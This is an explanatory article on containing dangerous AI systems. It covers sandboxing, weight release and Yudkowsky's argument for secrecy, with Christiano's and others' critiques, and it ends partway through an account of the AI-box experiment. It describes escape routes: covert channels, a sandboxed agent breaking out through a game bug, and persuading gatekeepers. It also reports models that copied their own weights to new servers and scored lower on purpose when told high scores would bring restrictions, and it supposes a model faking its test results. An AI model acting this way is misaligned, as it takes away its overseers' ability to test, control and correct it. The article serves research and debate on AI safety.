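# Containing dangerous AI systems, and the argument that releasing a general one widely could quickly end the world

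## What containing a dangerous AI means

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, containment means keeping an AI system from affecting the world except through channels its operators have approved. Older terms for this are "boxing" and "confinement". In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Bloom and Multicore divide the problem into preventing the system from acting on the outside world and preventing it from talking someone into letting it out.

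Most writing on containment is about general AI systems, which can do most kinds of intellectual work, rather than single-task programs such as chess engines. Some of it is about superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, and containment matters most when nobody can tell whether a system is misaligned. People disagree widely about how much containment is necessary. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the world would end if copies of a general AI became widespread, while several large companies publish capable models for anyone to download.

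### Isolation, screening and follow-up monitoring

People often use "containment" loosely for three measures: isolation, screening and follow-up monitoring. Only isolation keeps a system in, by restricting what it can reach. Screening means testing the system and checking who its users would be before giving them access. Follow-up monitoring means watching the system and its users afterward, while keeping the power to withdraw that access.

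Isolation usually means running the AI in a sandbox, a computing environment that its builders intend to keep separate from real systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls sandboxing an effective way to limit the harm that an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little supervision) can do. But a sandboxed agent cannot do jobs that require access to real systems.

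Containing a very capable system takes more than disconnecting it from the network. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists what else a container must do ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is another name for a general AI system). It must protect the logs from tampering, so that researchers see the computation that took place. It needs tripwires, which are automatic checks that halt the program if it enters parts of the computer it should not access. It must also let nothing carry over from one test to the next, and prevent two tests on the same hardware from signalling to each other. A disconnected machine meets few of these requirements. Even the disconnection is unreliable, because developers working around a technical problem may accidentally create a link, and because computers give off radio signals. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues knew of no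 software that met every requirement, though they thought that layers of existing tools could go a considerable way towards doing so.

They also sorted containment measures by how much effort they take and how much they limit the system's usefulness. Light measures take a developer about as much effort as adopting a software library. Heavy ones make the system much less useful, such as when an operator might let it answer only a handful of multiple-choice questions. Proposals for an "Oracle AI", which would only answer questions, belong to the same category.

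Screening a system depends on isolation, because testers have to run the system to learn whether it is dangerous, and running it may itself be dangerous. The results can also be misleading. Bengio and colleagues describe models whose written reasoning mentioned that they might be under evaluation, and experiments in which models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions on their release. Screening users is a separate job, since testing a model doesn't show whether the people who receive it intend harm, and checking those people doesn't show whether the model is misaligned.

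Once people have access to a model, its developer can still log their requests, filter its answers, close accounts or shut the system down. Bengio and colleagues note that some misuse is hard to detect this way, and that enforcement sometimes blocks useful safety research by outsiders. These measures work only while the model runs on machines the developer controls.

### Why nobody can withdraw published weights

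A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. When a company offers a model through its own servers, customers send requests and receive only the answers, while the weights stay with the company. The company can therefore monitor how the model is used, refuse a customer, fix a flaw for everyone at once, or switch the model off.

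A company that publishes open weights, which anyone can download, gives up all of these powers over the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes such releases as one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Websites that host the files can delete them. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual abusers, but a determined person needs only one copy stored elsewhere. The company can still publish fixes, but they reach only users who choose to install them. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards and then share the altered version.

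Open weights also have advantages. Outside researchers can examine the model directly, hospitals and firms can run it without sending private data to anyone, and speakers of smaller languages can adapt it to their needs. Bengio and colleagues say these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, but the argument is about what happens as models get stronger.

Withdrawing access to a hosted model also has limits. Closing an account stops further use, but it doesn't undo the answers the model has already given or the actions it has already taken. Other developers may also have trained their own models to imitate the system's outputs, a technique called distillation.

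### Four levels of exposure

Exposure is any contact between an AI and people, networks or machines outside its containment. It usually grows in steps, and at each step the developer has to trust more people.

The lowest level of exposure is an isolated test, in which the system runs in a sandbox and only its testers see its output. This still involves some exposure because the testers may act on what they see.

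The next stage is staff use, or internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the evaluation group Apollo Research, defines as the deployment of AI systems within the companies that develop them. Employees are using the system for real work, though from outside this can look like continued testing. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), staff often use a differently configured system, with privileged access, for high-stakes purposes. Public complaints often push a company to fix a released product, but the public can't complain about a system it has never seen.

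With vetted access, the developer lets approved outside people or organisations use the model. If they use it through the developer's servers, the developer can still cut them off. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual, gated and hosted release among the strategies a developer might choose depending on the level of risk. A developer can also let in progressively larger groups, so that faults are found while few people are using the model.

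Broad release lets the general public use a system or download it. A chatbot that anyone can use could reach as many people as weights that anyone can download, but the company can still turn off the chatbot. Downloadable weights are the most extreme form of broad release, because the developer's monitoring ends once people download them.

A thief can move a model up this scale, from an isolated test to uncontrolled circulation, without anyone approving its release.

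### Three dangers

One danger is that the system acts on its own goals, which need not be malicious or even unusual. Babcock and colleagues imagine an AI that learns to play Super Mario Brothers and aims only for a high score. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them run their own code, and the AI could use such a bug to set its score to the largest number the game can store. If the software around the game can register a larger number, further bugs might take the AI out of the game and onto the host computer, where it might discover the internet and many other games of Mario with low scores. The scenario is invented, but part of it resembles a laboratory study reported by Bengio and colleagues, in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers.

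Another danger is that a user uses the system to cause harm. The system may be working exactly as its developer designed it, and cutting it off from the internet does little good if a person can read the answer and take it elsewhere. How many people could do this depends partly on the resources required. Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and skill, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups.

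The remaining danger is that someone steals the system's weights. Stolen weights carry the risks of open weights, and a thief isn't restrained by a reputation, customers or a legal department. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. They expect some of the protections needed, such as a secure hardware supply, to take years.

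| Danger | Isolation | Screening | Follow-up monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system acts on its own goals | Main defence: limits what the system can reach | Tests may expose the goals, unless the system behaves differently under test | Can catch and stop misbehaviour while the developer still runs the model |
| A user turns it to harm | Little help once the user can read the answers | Tests show what harm is possible; identity checks turn some people away | Main defence against users who passed the checks |
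| A thief copies it | Main defence, here facing outward: keeps intruders away from the weights | Checks on staff and contractors | May detect the break-in; blind to what the thief does later |

The top row is disputed. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that it does so. One of the two organisations behind that judgement publishes open models itself, which is a reason for some caution. But the judgement covers only the evidence so far, and they promise in their framework to add the risk if new evidence appears. It seems fairly clear how open release would increase the risk from a system able to act against its operators over long periods, since the developer could no longer monitor it or switch it off. This does not settle whether existing open models are close to having that ability.

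### Where the idea came from

The containment problem predates any AI that would need containing. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973), a computer scientist at Xerox, asked how a customer can run somebody else's program on confidential data and be sure that it does not secretly send the data to the program's owner. Lampson noted that the customer can see a wrong answer and complain about it, whereas a leak will generally leave no sign.

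Some leaks are crude, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can read later. Others use features that people don't usually think of as a means of communication. A program might encode a few bits in the bill it issues. It might signal ones and zeros by holding a file open or leaving it free, while a second program repeatedly checks whether the file is available. It might also vary how hard it works the computer, so that an accomplice can read the message from the changes in speed. Lampson called this use of system load a covert channel, meaning one "not intended for information transfer at all".

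Forbidding a confined program from ever calling another program would be enough to stop every leak. Lampson dismissed total isolation as impractical, because it would rule out even routine requests to the operating system, which can also carry a signal. He proposed a set of weaker rules instead. Any program that the confined one calls must be either trusted or itself confined. The customer must determine in advance what goes into every channel, including the covert ones, and the operating system must enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down. Where that would be too inefficient, the customer can settle for a limit on how much could leak. Lampson believed that such a system was possible, but conceded that there was probably no rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

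Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem* traces AI containment back to Lampson's note. The main difference is that in Lampson's examples a human owner has planned the leak beforehand, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could look for channels by itself.

The other source is from the previous decade. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". This assumes that improvements do not become harder to find faster than the designers become cleverer, which Good did not argue for. His hopeful conclusion was that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, so long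 as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that confining a superhuman machine is "intrinsically impractical". He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who held that people could confine such machines, examine their results and use them safely. If you were locked in your house, with only a narrow data link to captors who thought a million times more slowly than you, a year of your thinking would take about half a minute of their time. Sooner or later, Vinge argued, you would come up with helpful advice that happened to set you free. He also thought that building strict rules into the machine's mind would not solve the problem, because a machine safe enough to trust would be less able than an unrestricted one, and competition would favour the unrestricted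 one.

In the house analogy, the prisoner wants to leave and has a link wide enough to carry persuasive advice. A real system might lack one or both. Operators could narrow the link, as Lampson had suggested for covert channels, but that would make the system less useful. Yampolskiy's position is between Drexler's and Vinge's. He thinks secure confinement is unlikely to last but could give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

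## Yudkowsky's argument that widespread copies of a general AI would end the world

Yudkowsky expects a period when several groups have a general AI system that nobody yet knows how to make safe, and when any one of them could end the world, even without meaning to, by running it at full power. He set out the argument in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of the qualities he thinks an AI project needs to avoid catastrophe. He wrote it in November 2017 for a researcher who had asked what a good project would look like. His colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, published it almost unedited in May 2022, after several failed attempts to produce a revision they liked. By then he had made parts of the argument more specific and become more pessimistic.

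### The premises

Yudkowsky did not number his premises. Put in order, they are roughly these:

1. Whoever holds the system can turn it up, by giving it more computing power or removing its safeguards, and beyond some level of capability a misaligned system would kill everyone.
2. The developers who first build such a system will not know how to align it well enough to run it at that level, and finding out will take them at least a year.
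3. Rivals will have a comparable system before the developers find out.
4. At least one of the holders will turn it up.
5. Nobody else will be able to stop it, so it only has to happen once.

Yudkowsky imagines that the first developers will be cautious and will have given up some capability to make the system easier to inspect. Anyone with the code could reverse those choices. He wrote that a leak to the wider world during this period "automatically results in the world being turned into paperclips". Paperclips are the field's standard example of a worthless goal, one that a very capable system might use all the matter it can reach to pursue.

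The belief that a misaligned system would be lethal, and not merely unhelpful, rests on two older ideas. "Orthogonality" is the idea that a mind of any ability could have almost any goal, so intelligence does not by itself give a mind good goals. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that many different goals would give a system the same reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. As a participant pointed out in the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a review of Yudkowsky's predictions, orthogonality concerns which minds are possible, not which of them a given training method will produce. Yudkowsky's argument therefore also needs the claim that developers cannot reliably choose the goals that their training instils.

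Yudkowsky has said he would consider a powerful AI aligned enough if it had less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. But he also wants it to be able to carry out a "pivotal act", his term for an action that prevents anyone else from building a lethal AI. He thinks any system too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to do this. In his view, developers therefore have to align a dangerous system using methods they could test safely only on weaker ones, and they don't get another attempt if the methods fail.

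Yudkowsky's estimates of how fast rivals catch up have varied. In 2017 he wanted a responsible project to be at least one year ahead, and preferably two. By 2021 he spoke of another group building a lethal system three months to two years after the first. In 2022 he guessed that five more groups would have the ability within two years of the leader. He does not derive these guesses from data. His argument requires only that aligning a system take longer than it takes rivals to catch up. Leaks would narrow the gap further. In the 2017 document he supposed that if only the key ideas and lessons got out, somebody could build an unalignable system with a tenth of the labour.

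Yudkowsky gives several reasons why someone with a copy would turn up the system's power. Some developers don't believe in the danger, and some expect to make money. A government that does believe in the danger may still fear that another will act first. In one of his scenarios, the intelligence services of three countries each steal a copy. Two of the countries sensibly decline to run it, but the third passes it to several companies.

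Yudkowsky asserts the last premise more than he argues for it. He assumes that the first safe AGI would be heavily restricted, that its makers would barely be able to control it, and that it would lose to an unrestricted superintelligence. If so, letting copies circulate freely would be unsafe even after somebody had solved alignment, because a holder might remove the restrictions, deliberately or by mistake.

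### Secrecy and the need to know

If a single leak is fatal, ordinary commercial confidentiality is not enough. Yudkowsky graded projects on how much they kept secret, which he called closure, and on how well they protected those secrets.

| Grade | Closure | Operational security |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Staff can get away with not publishing a discovery, at some personal cost | Strangers cannot wander through the building |
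| Improving | A closed group works inside an open organisation, with management's approval | Encryption and non-disclosure agreements keep out amateurs |
| Adequate | Everyone accepts secrecy, and staff learn only what their work requires | Staff pass checks like those for a government security clearance, and the code sits in a guarded server room with no outside connection |
| Excellent | (no such grade) | Military-grade protection |

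Yudkowsky thought a project needed at least the "adequate" grade of security. At that grade, a major government could still steal the code, but not silently or by routine methods. He doubted that anyone should try for military-grade protection, because he would not trust the organizations able to provide that protection to control the system.

When two projects merge, the combined project gets the lower of their grades. If a project with strict screening joins one that relies on non-disclosure agreements, the combined staff includes unscreened people. The rules also apply to the board. In an adequate project, the board would not object if the technical staff had prepared to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decided to publish the AI.

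The need-to-know rule exists because a secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. In 2021 Yudkowsky considered a company in which 150 people know an idea and every system administrator can open the code. He expected some of them to chat about it over a beer, and people of doubtful loyalty to copy it once a crisis became visible. A commenter on the 2017 document pointed out that none of these rules would prevent a researcher from resigning and taking what they have learned to a competitor.

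People at AI companies often object that secrecy is pointless because somebody else will publish a similar idea six months later. Yudkowsky replies that the time left before AGI is a shared resource and each disclosure uses some of it up. Announcing a result uses a little, a paper explaining the method uses more, and releasing the code or the model uses the most. Six months matters a great deal if alignment takes a year. A laboratory also can't wait until its system is obviously dangerous to stop publishing, because by then outsiders would have almost everything they need.

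This seems a good answer to the claim that delay is worthless, but delay only helps if people use the time well. Yudkowsky made much the same point when somebody suggested slowing research by making the public afraid of it. He asked what a two-year delay would be for if everyone died at the end. Secrecy may also hinder the alignment work that the delay is meant to allow. Rob Bensinger, the MIRI colleague who published the 2017 document, wrote beneath it that he would like hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches to alignment. Outsiders can develop theories in public, but they can't test them on a system that only a few screened staff may see.

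Strict secrecy also concentrates power. Yudkowsky expected that whoever ran the first safe AGI would be able to veto anything anyone did with such systems. He worried that the wrong people in that position could permanently ruin the future, and governments would probably start worrying about who held that power even sooner.

### A system that disobeys and a system that obeys

The premises describe a misaligned system that kills everyone, including whoever runs it. People also argue against releasing powerful AI widely for a different reason, which is that even an obedient system becomes fatal once it reaches someone who asks it for mass destruction.

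Screening users helps only against misuse, because increasing the power of a misaligned system is just as deadly for a kind and careful user as for a malicious one. Solving alignment would remove the danger from misaligned systems, but it might make misuse worse, because more systems would then do exactly what their users asked.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a theory that covers both dangers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

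Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He means that states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, that the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and that people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is much lower than the extinction Yudkowsky has in mind.

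Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. The physicist who discovers this cannot persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which spreads the secret further, and eventually it reaches someone in the apocalyptic residual. An obedient AI that could give any user the means of mass destruction would be the same kind of black ball, which Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability.

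A misaligned AI is closer to Bostrom's examples of accidents. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, American scientists expected a thermonuclear test, Castle Bravo, to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation. In Yudkowsky's scenario, someone who has a copy of the AI and sincerely thinks it is safe could make a similar error (Type-0). Someone who knows the risk but fears that a rival will go first has what Bostrom classes as an incentive problem (Type-2a). Better information might stop the first person, but the second would need an agreement with the rival.

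Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis gives Yudkowsky's argument limited support, because it does not imply that general AI is a black ball. Bostrom also thinks that general protection against technologies that give individuals the means of mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world.

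### How much the number of holders matters

The idea that somebody will turn the system up has a simple mathematical form. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want the common good and can each take some action alone. The action has a true value *V*, which nobody knows. Each member's estimate of it is *V* plus a random error, and members act if their own estimate is above zero. If *V* is negative and each member has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it positive, the chance that at least one of *N* members acts is

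1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose the true value of acting is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would mistakenly act about 16% of the time. The chance that somebody acts rises to about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. This happens even though nobody in the group is biased or selfish, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic member's estimate, not the average.

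One of the historical examples given by Bostrom and colleagues closely parallels the release of a dangerous model. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed this secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether that did more harm than good. They are confident that Thomas Austin did more harm than good by releasing European rabbits in Australia in 1859.

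They propose that people in this position be less willing to act alone, whether by discussing the matter first, deferring to the group, or demanding stronger evidence. In one of their calculations, a member of a group of four should act only if the benefit appears to be at least one standard deviation above zero. The same reasoning applies to people who can block a good action alone, such as a state whose refusal stops a treaty from taking effect. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against this view, and its author observes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting.

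For AI, the model understates the risk in one way and overstates it in another. Developers make honest errors, and they also have commercial motives, which make them more likely to act. But they read the same research and hire from the same universities, so their errors are not independent, and the group behaves more like one person.

The result depends heavily on the holders' risks being independent. If each holder of a dangerous system had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in any given year, regardless of what the others did, the same formula would give a total risk of about 1% a year for ten holders and about 63% for a thousand. (The 0.1% is only illustrative, as nobody has measured such a rate.) To bring the risk from a thousand holders down to 1%, each would have to be about a hundred times safer.

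Now suppose the holders all run copies of one model, and the risk comes from a flaw that either every copy has or none has. If there is a 1% chance that the flaw exists and, if it does, each holder has a 10% chance of setting it off within the year, the risk from a single holder is still 0.1%. But the total risk can't exceed 1%, however many copies there are.

| Holders | Yearly risk if holders are independent | First-year risk if all copies share one flaw or none |
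|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |

If a thousand holders pose independent risks and the first year passes safely, the risk in the second year is still 63%. But if the danger was a shared flaw, a safe year among a thousand holders is nearly conclusive evidence that the flaw is absent, as long as nobody changes the model or runs it in a new way.

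Yudkowsky's argument combines the two cases. He is almost certain that the system would be misaligned, and he thinks every copy would share that flaw. But holders would differ in whether they turn the system up. If each had a one in ten chance of doing so in a given year, ten holders would bring the yearly risk to 65%. So in his argument, each new holder adds risk because that holder might turn the system up. In the misuse case, users' intentions vary in a similar way, although they are not fully independent either, since one spectacular attack can inspire others.

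This also limits how much containment can achieve by reducing the number of groups that have a system. The last few would probably be the companies and governments with the most computing power, which are also best able to make the system more capable.

### What "quickly" means

Yudkowsky estimates that months or a few years would pass between the arrival of the first AI system that could become lethal and the moment someone with a copy makes it lethal. He expects people to lose the ability to regain control soon after that, because of copying, speed and self-improvement.

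Training a large model is slow and expensive, but a finished one can be duplicated by copying its files, and every copy has all the skills of the original. Software may also work faster than people. A thousand copies that each worked ten times as fast as a person would do ten thousand person-years of work in one year, if the work divided up neatly. Much research doesn't divide up that way, because experiments take time and depend on one another.

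Self-improvement of the kind Good described would add to this, though by 2021 Yudkowsky thought it might not be necessary, since recent systems had improved so much from extra computing power alone. A system that could turn such gains into control of the physical world, or persuade people to act for it, might win before most people knew there was a conflict. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because it assumes that thinking can replace a lot of slow physical work.

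In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) disputes much of Yudkowsky's case but agrees that an AI catastrophe may well look like an abrupt coup, with little chance for people to resist. He expects the move from AI that has a large effect on the world to AI that has transformed it beyond recognition to take years rather than decades, with a real chance that it takes only months. He also thinks humanity would have very little hope of keeping control if an incredibly powerful misaligned system were running somewhere on a server farm. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about what the world would look like by the time such a system existed.

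### Whether gradual progress would give enough warning

Christiano argues that the world will already have changed by the time an AI can decisively overpower humanity, because somewhat weaker systems will have either caused a catastrophe in some more mundane way or greatly advanced human research. The common-sense reason to expect weaker systems first, given in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, is that anyone who can build something impressive now could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier. People would then see the danger growing and have some time to prepare.

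If AI systems become useful for research before they become lethal, they can speed up work on alignment, and the developers may finish it before rivals catch up. Christiano expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also be greatly accelerating alignment research. Earlier systems could also help defend against a hostile one, by demonstrating the risks to sceptics and by taking the opportunities it would need in order to grow, so on this view nobody has to save the world with a single act.

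He also objects to the idea of one leading group performing such an act in secret. A group strong enough to stop everyone else from building AGI could dictate a new world order, and states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard it would be to hide such a plan and how forcefully governments would react.

Yudkowsky replies that some problems won't appear in weaker systems. If an AI hides its aims until it is sure of winning, for example, its developers won't see the problem while they can still correct it. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception deliberately in systems too weak to succeed at it. He agrees that developers must get the first critical attempt right, but he thinks they can learn a lot from failures before then.

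A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* combines the two views, suggesting that AI could improve gradually and predictably and then jump to superintelligence. The jump would happen because it may be hard to stop at a system that can do research by itself but is not yet far more capable than people. Plans that rely on AI defenders need that stopping point. Whether it exists, and how long it lasts, may matter more than how smooth the earlier progress was.

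Christiano is also not optimistic that warnings would lead people to prepare. He thinks there will probably be no strong agreement about the danger until AI systems pose a serious existential risk every year, and he says the response to COVID-19 lowered his confidence that humanity would handle the danger well.

So far, Christiano's picture of gradual progress has fitted events somewhat better. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* notes that the sharp jump in capability had still not arrived by 2026, even though companies were already using AI heavily in AI research. But a participant in the discussion who had recently spoken to Christiano reported that he now gives only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, meaning that the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year.

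### Slow adoption and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), arguing that AI resembles earlier general technologies. In his slides of the same title, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects unfold over decades, because people have to build products, reorganise their work and deal with regulation before a new capability affects the economy.

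Slow adoption by itself does not answer Yudkowsky's argument. A hospital may take ten years to trust a new system, but a thief or a reckless start-up can skip the hospital's procedures, and on his premises one holder is enough to end the world. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that slow adoption supports their conclusions about jobs, while their conclusions about safety rest on resilience, meaning defences spread throughout society. They call attempts to keep AI out of most people's hands brittle, because these depend on a single chokepoint and offer no further protection once someone gets past it.

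This is a serious criticism of containment, and Yudkowsky's own scenarios of theft support it. It is most convincing for misuse of moderately capable systems, where better computer security and similar measures reduce the harm any user can do. It is less convincing against a superintelligence, since a society can't easily prepare defences against methods nobody has thought of. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, warn that drastic interventions based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI could make matters much worse.

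Their critics challenge the forecast itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that people can make it safe by controlling it without aligning it. *AI is not normal technology* grants that adoption is slow where mistakes are dangerous, but its author still thinks AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

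### A balance among many AIs

If a thousand people each have a powerful AI, most of them will want to keep living. Perhaps their systems could detect and restrain the few dangerous ones, much as ordinary people restrain the few criminals among them. On this view, a wide release might be safer than a narrow one because no single system could dominate the rest.

The shared-flaw calculation shows a weakness in this argument. If all thousand systems are copies of one misaligned model, the systems acting as guards have the same flaw as the one they are guarding against. A balance would need systems with different origins, or at least different flaws. Even then, Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems with different goals to make agreements that leave humanity out, perhaps by inspecting each other's code to check that a promise is binding.

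Christiano doubts that this will matter early on. He thinks the first powerful systems will probably be too messy for anyone to verify a promise by reading their code, so they will have to judge one another by behaviour, as people do. He also thinks developers don't need to rely on what the systems want, because they can train one AI to find convincing objections to another's proposals and keep the versions that do it well. The objections would help human overseers judge the proposals, if the overseers can tell good objections from bad ones.

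Yudkowsky's other reason for doubting a balance is that systems restricted for safety would be at a disadvantage against unrestricted ones. The defenders could still win if they had far more computing power or a head start, which they might well have over anyone using published weights, since downloadable models have generally trailed the best private ones. But nobody knows how large the disadvantage or the lead would be, so it is unclear which would matter more. Defence also gets harder the more damage an attacker can do before anyone responds. In Bostrom's imagined history in which nuclear explosives are easy to make, law-abiding citizens with their own explosives would have protected nobody.

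### What the safe releases so far can show

By 2026 developers had released many general AI systems, some as downloadable weights, and none had caused anything like the catastrophe Yudkowsky describes. He argues that systems become lethal above some threshold of capability. The safe releases are consistent with a threshold those systems hadn't reached, but also with there being no threshold, so they don't show which view is correct.

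Safe releases can rule out low thresholds for lethality. Suppose that some years ago a person thought AI was equally likely to become lethal at a low, medium or high level of ability, or never. Systems then pass the low and medium levels without disaster, which leaves "high" and "never" at 50% each. The chance that AI ever becomes lethal has fallen from 75% to 50%, so the safe releases do count against the argument. But the chance that the high level is the lethal one has risen from 25% to 50%. Somebody who started with 70% on "never" and 10% on each of the others would move to 87.5% on "never" and 12.5% on "high". The two people still disagree widely after seeing the same record, mostly because they started with different beliefs.

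One commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* imagines capability rising steadily while risk stays flat and then climbs steeply. In this scenario, several models in a row seem harmless, and the next is probably fine. The one after that is no bigger an improvement than usual, but it fakes its test results until the company is using it internally.

Anyone can defend such a claim indefinitely by moving the threshold just above the latest model. Christiano complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky's record is impossible to assess because his predictions take effect only at some later point. Evidence about the argument's separate premises would be more useful than another safe release. On alignment, the 2026 review points out that current AI agents accept changed instructions mid-task without resisting, which looks encouraging. A commenter replies that resistance may appear only as systems become more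 coherent in pursuing their goals.

Another participant reads the safety reports of the AI company Anthropic as showing less assurance about newer models. On this reading, the company's methods for detecting misalignment rely substantially on the models being unable to hide it, and that inability is becoming less dependable. A safe record that depends on this inability is little evidence of how models will behave once they can hide misalignment.

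## The AI-box experiment and the danger of conversation alone

In 2002 Yudkowsky devised a game to test whether a confined AI could get out by conversation alone. People had often told him that a dangerous AI would be harmless if it could only exchange text with its programmers. When he replied that a superintelligence would persuade the programmers to release it, these people answered that they could always say no. So he offered to play the AI himself and to pay his opponent $10 if he failed to get out.

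In the AI-box experiment, one person plays the confined AI and another plays a gatekeeper who has resolved not to release it. They type to each other in private for at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper chooses to let the AI out.

### The rules

Yudkowsky played the first two games with no agreed rules except secrecy and the two-hour minimum, then wrote a fuller protocol for later players. He says he had followed the AI player's half of it from the start. The AI player may lie and may promise anything within the story, but cannot offer or threaten anything real. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count. Neither does getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint or a limited internet connection that a real AI could obviously use to escape.

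The gatekeeper may argue, refuse to argue, reason badly or drop out of character, but must keep talking until the time is up. The gatekeeper has sole authority to release the AI and cannot consult anyone. The AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs within the story, and can declare that a week has passed if the gatekeeper asks for a week to think.

A real laboratory could give its gatekeeper that week, along with colleagues and independent tests, so the game favours the AI player in these respects. But a real AI might have months rather than hours to persuade people, and it could get out without anyone's formal consent if somebody carelessly acted on its advice. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers but said he had no time to run them.

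### Wins and losses

Yudkowsky's first gatekeeper was Nathan Russell in March 2002, and his second was David McFadzean that July, for $20. Both let him out, although McFadzean knew that Russell had already done so. People then began offering much larger sums, such as $5,000, if he could persuade them. Yudkowsky (2008) recalled in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he played against three of them after checking that they could afford to lose the money. He won the first of these games and lost the next two. He then stopped, partly because he disliked what losing did to him.

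Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games, with no time limit, against people he had approached. Bloom and Multicore report that Corwin and Yudkowsky were let out on many occasions but not all, and give no separate count for Corwin. A commenter on a later game, relying on what they called an "extremely fallible" memory, recalled a series, possibly Corwin's, in which everybody released the AI except one woman, who refused to discuss the matter beyond a certain point.

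The best-documented later player is Tuxedage, a user of the discussion site LessWrong. He lost his first game as the AI in January 2013. That September, he reported in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* that he had won once as gatekeeper and once as the AI, against a player called SoundLogic. Later that month, his *AI Box Experiment Update #3* described two more games as the AI, both of which he lost. His opponents in those games paid $300 to play, which would have risen to $750 if they had released him.

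In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch (2024) describes starting a game certain of winning, then releasing the AI, played by a housemate called Ra, after about four hours. Other AI players have failed. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss to an anonymous gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting, and the reading list kept by Bloom and Multicore includes a 2022 account of a gatekeeper's victory.

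| AI player | Games | Conditions | Released | Kept in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | $10 and $20 at stake | 2 | 0 |
| Yudkowsky, by 2008 | 3 | Thousands of dollars at stake | 1 | 2 |
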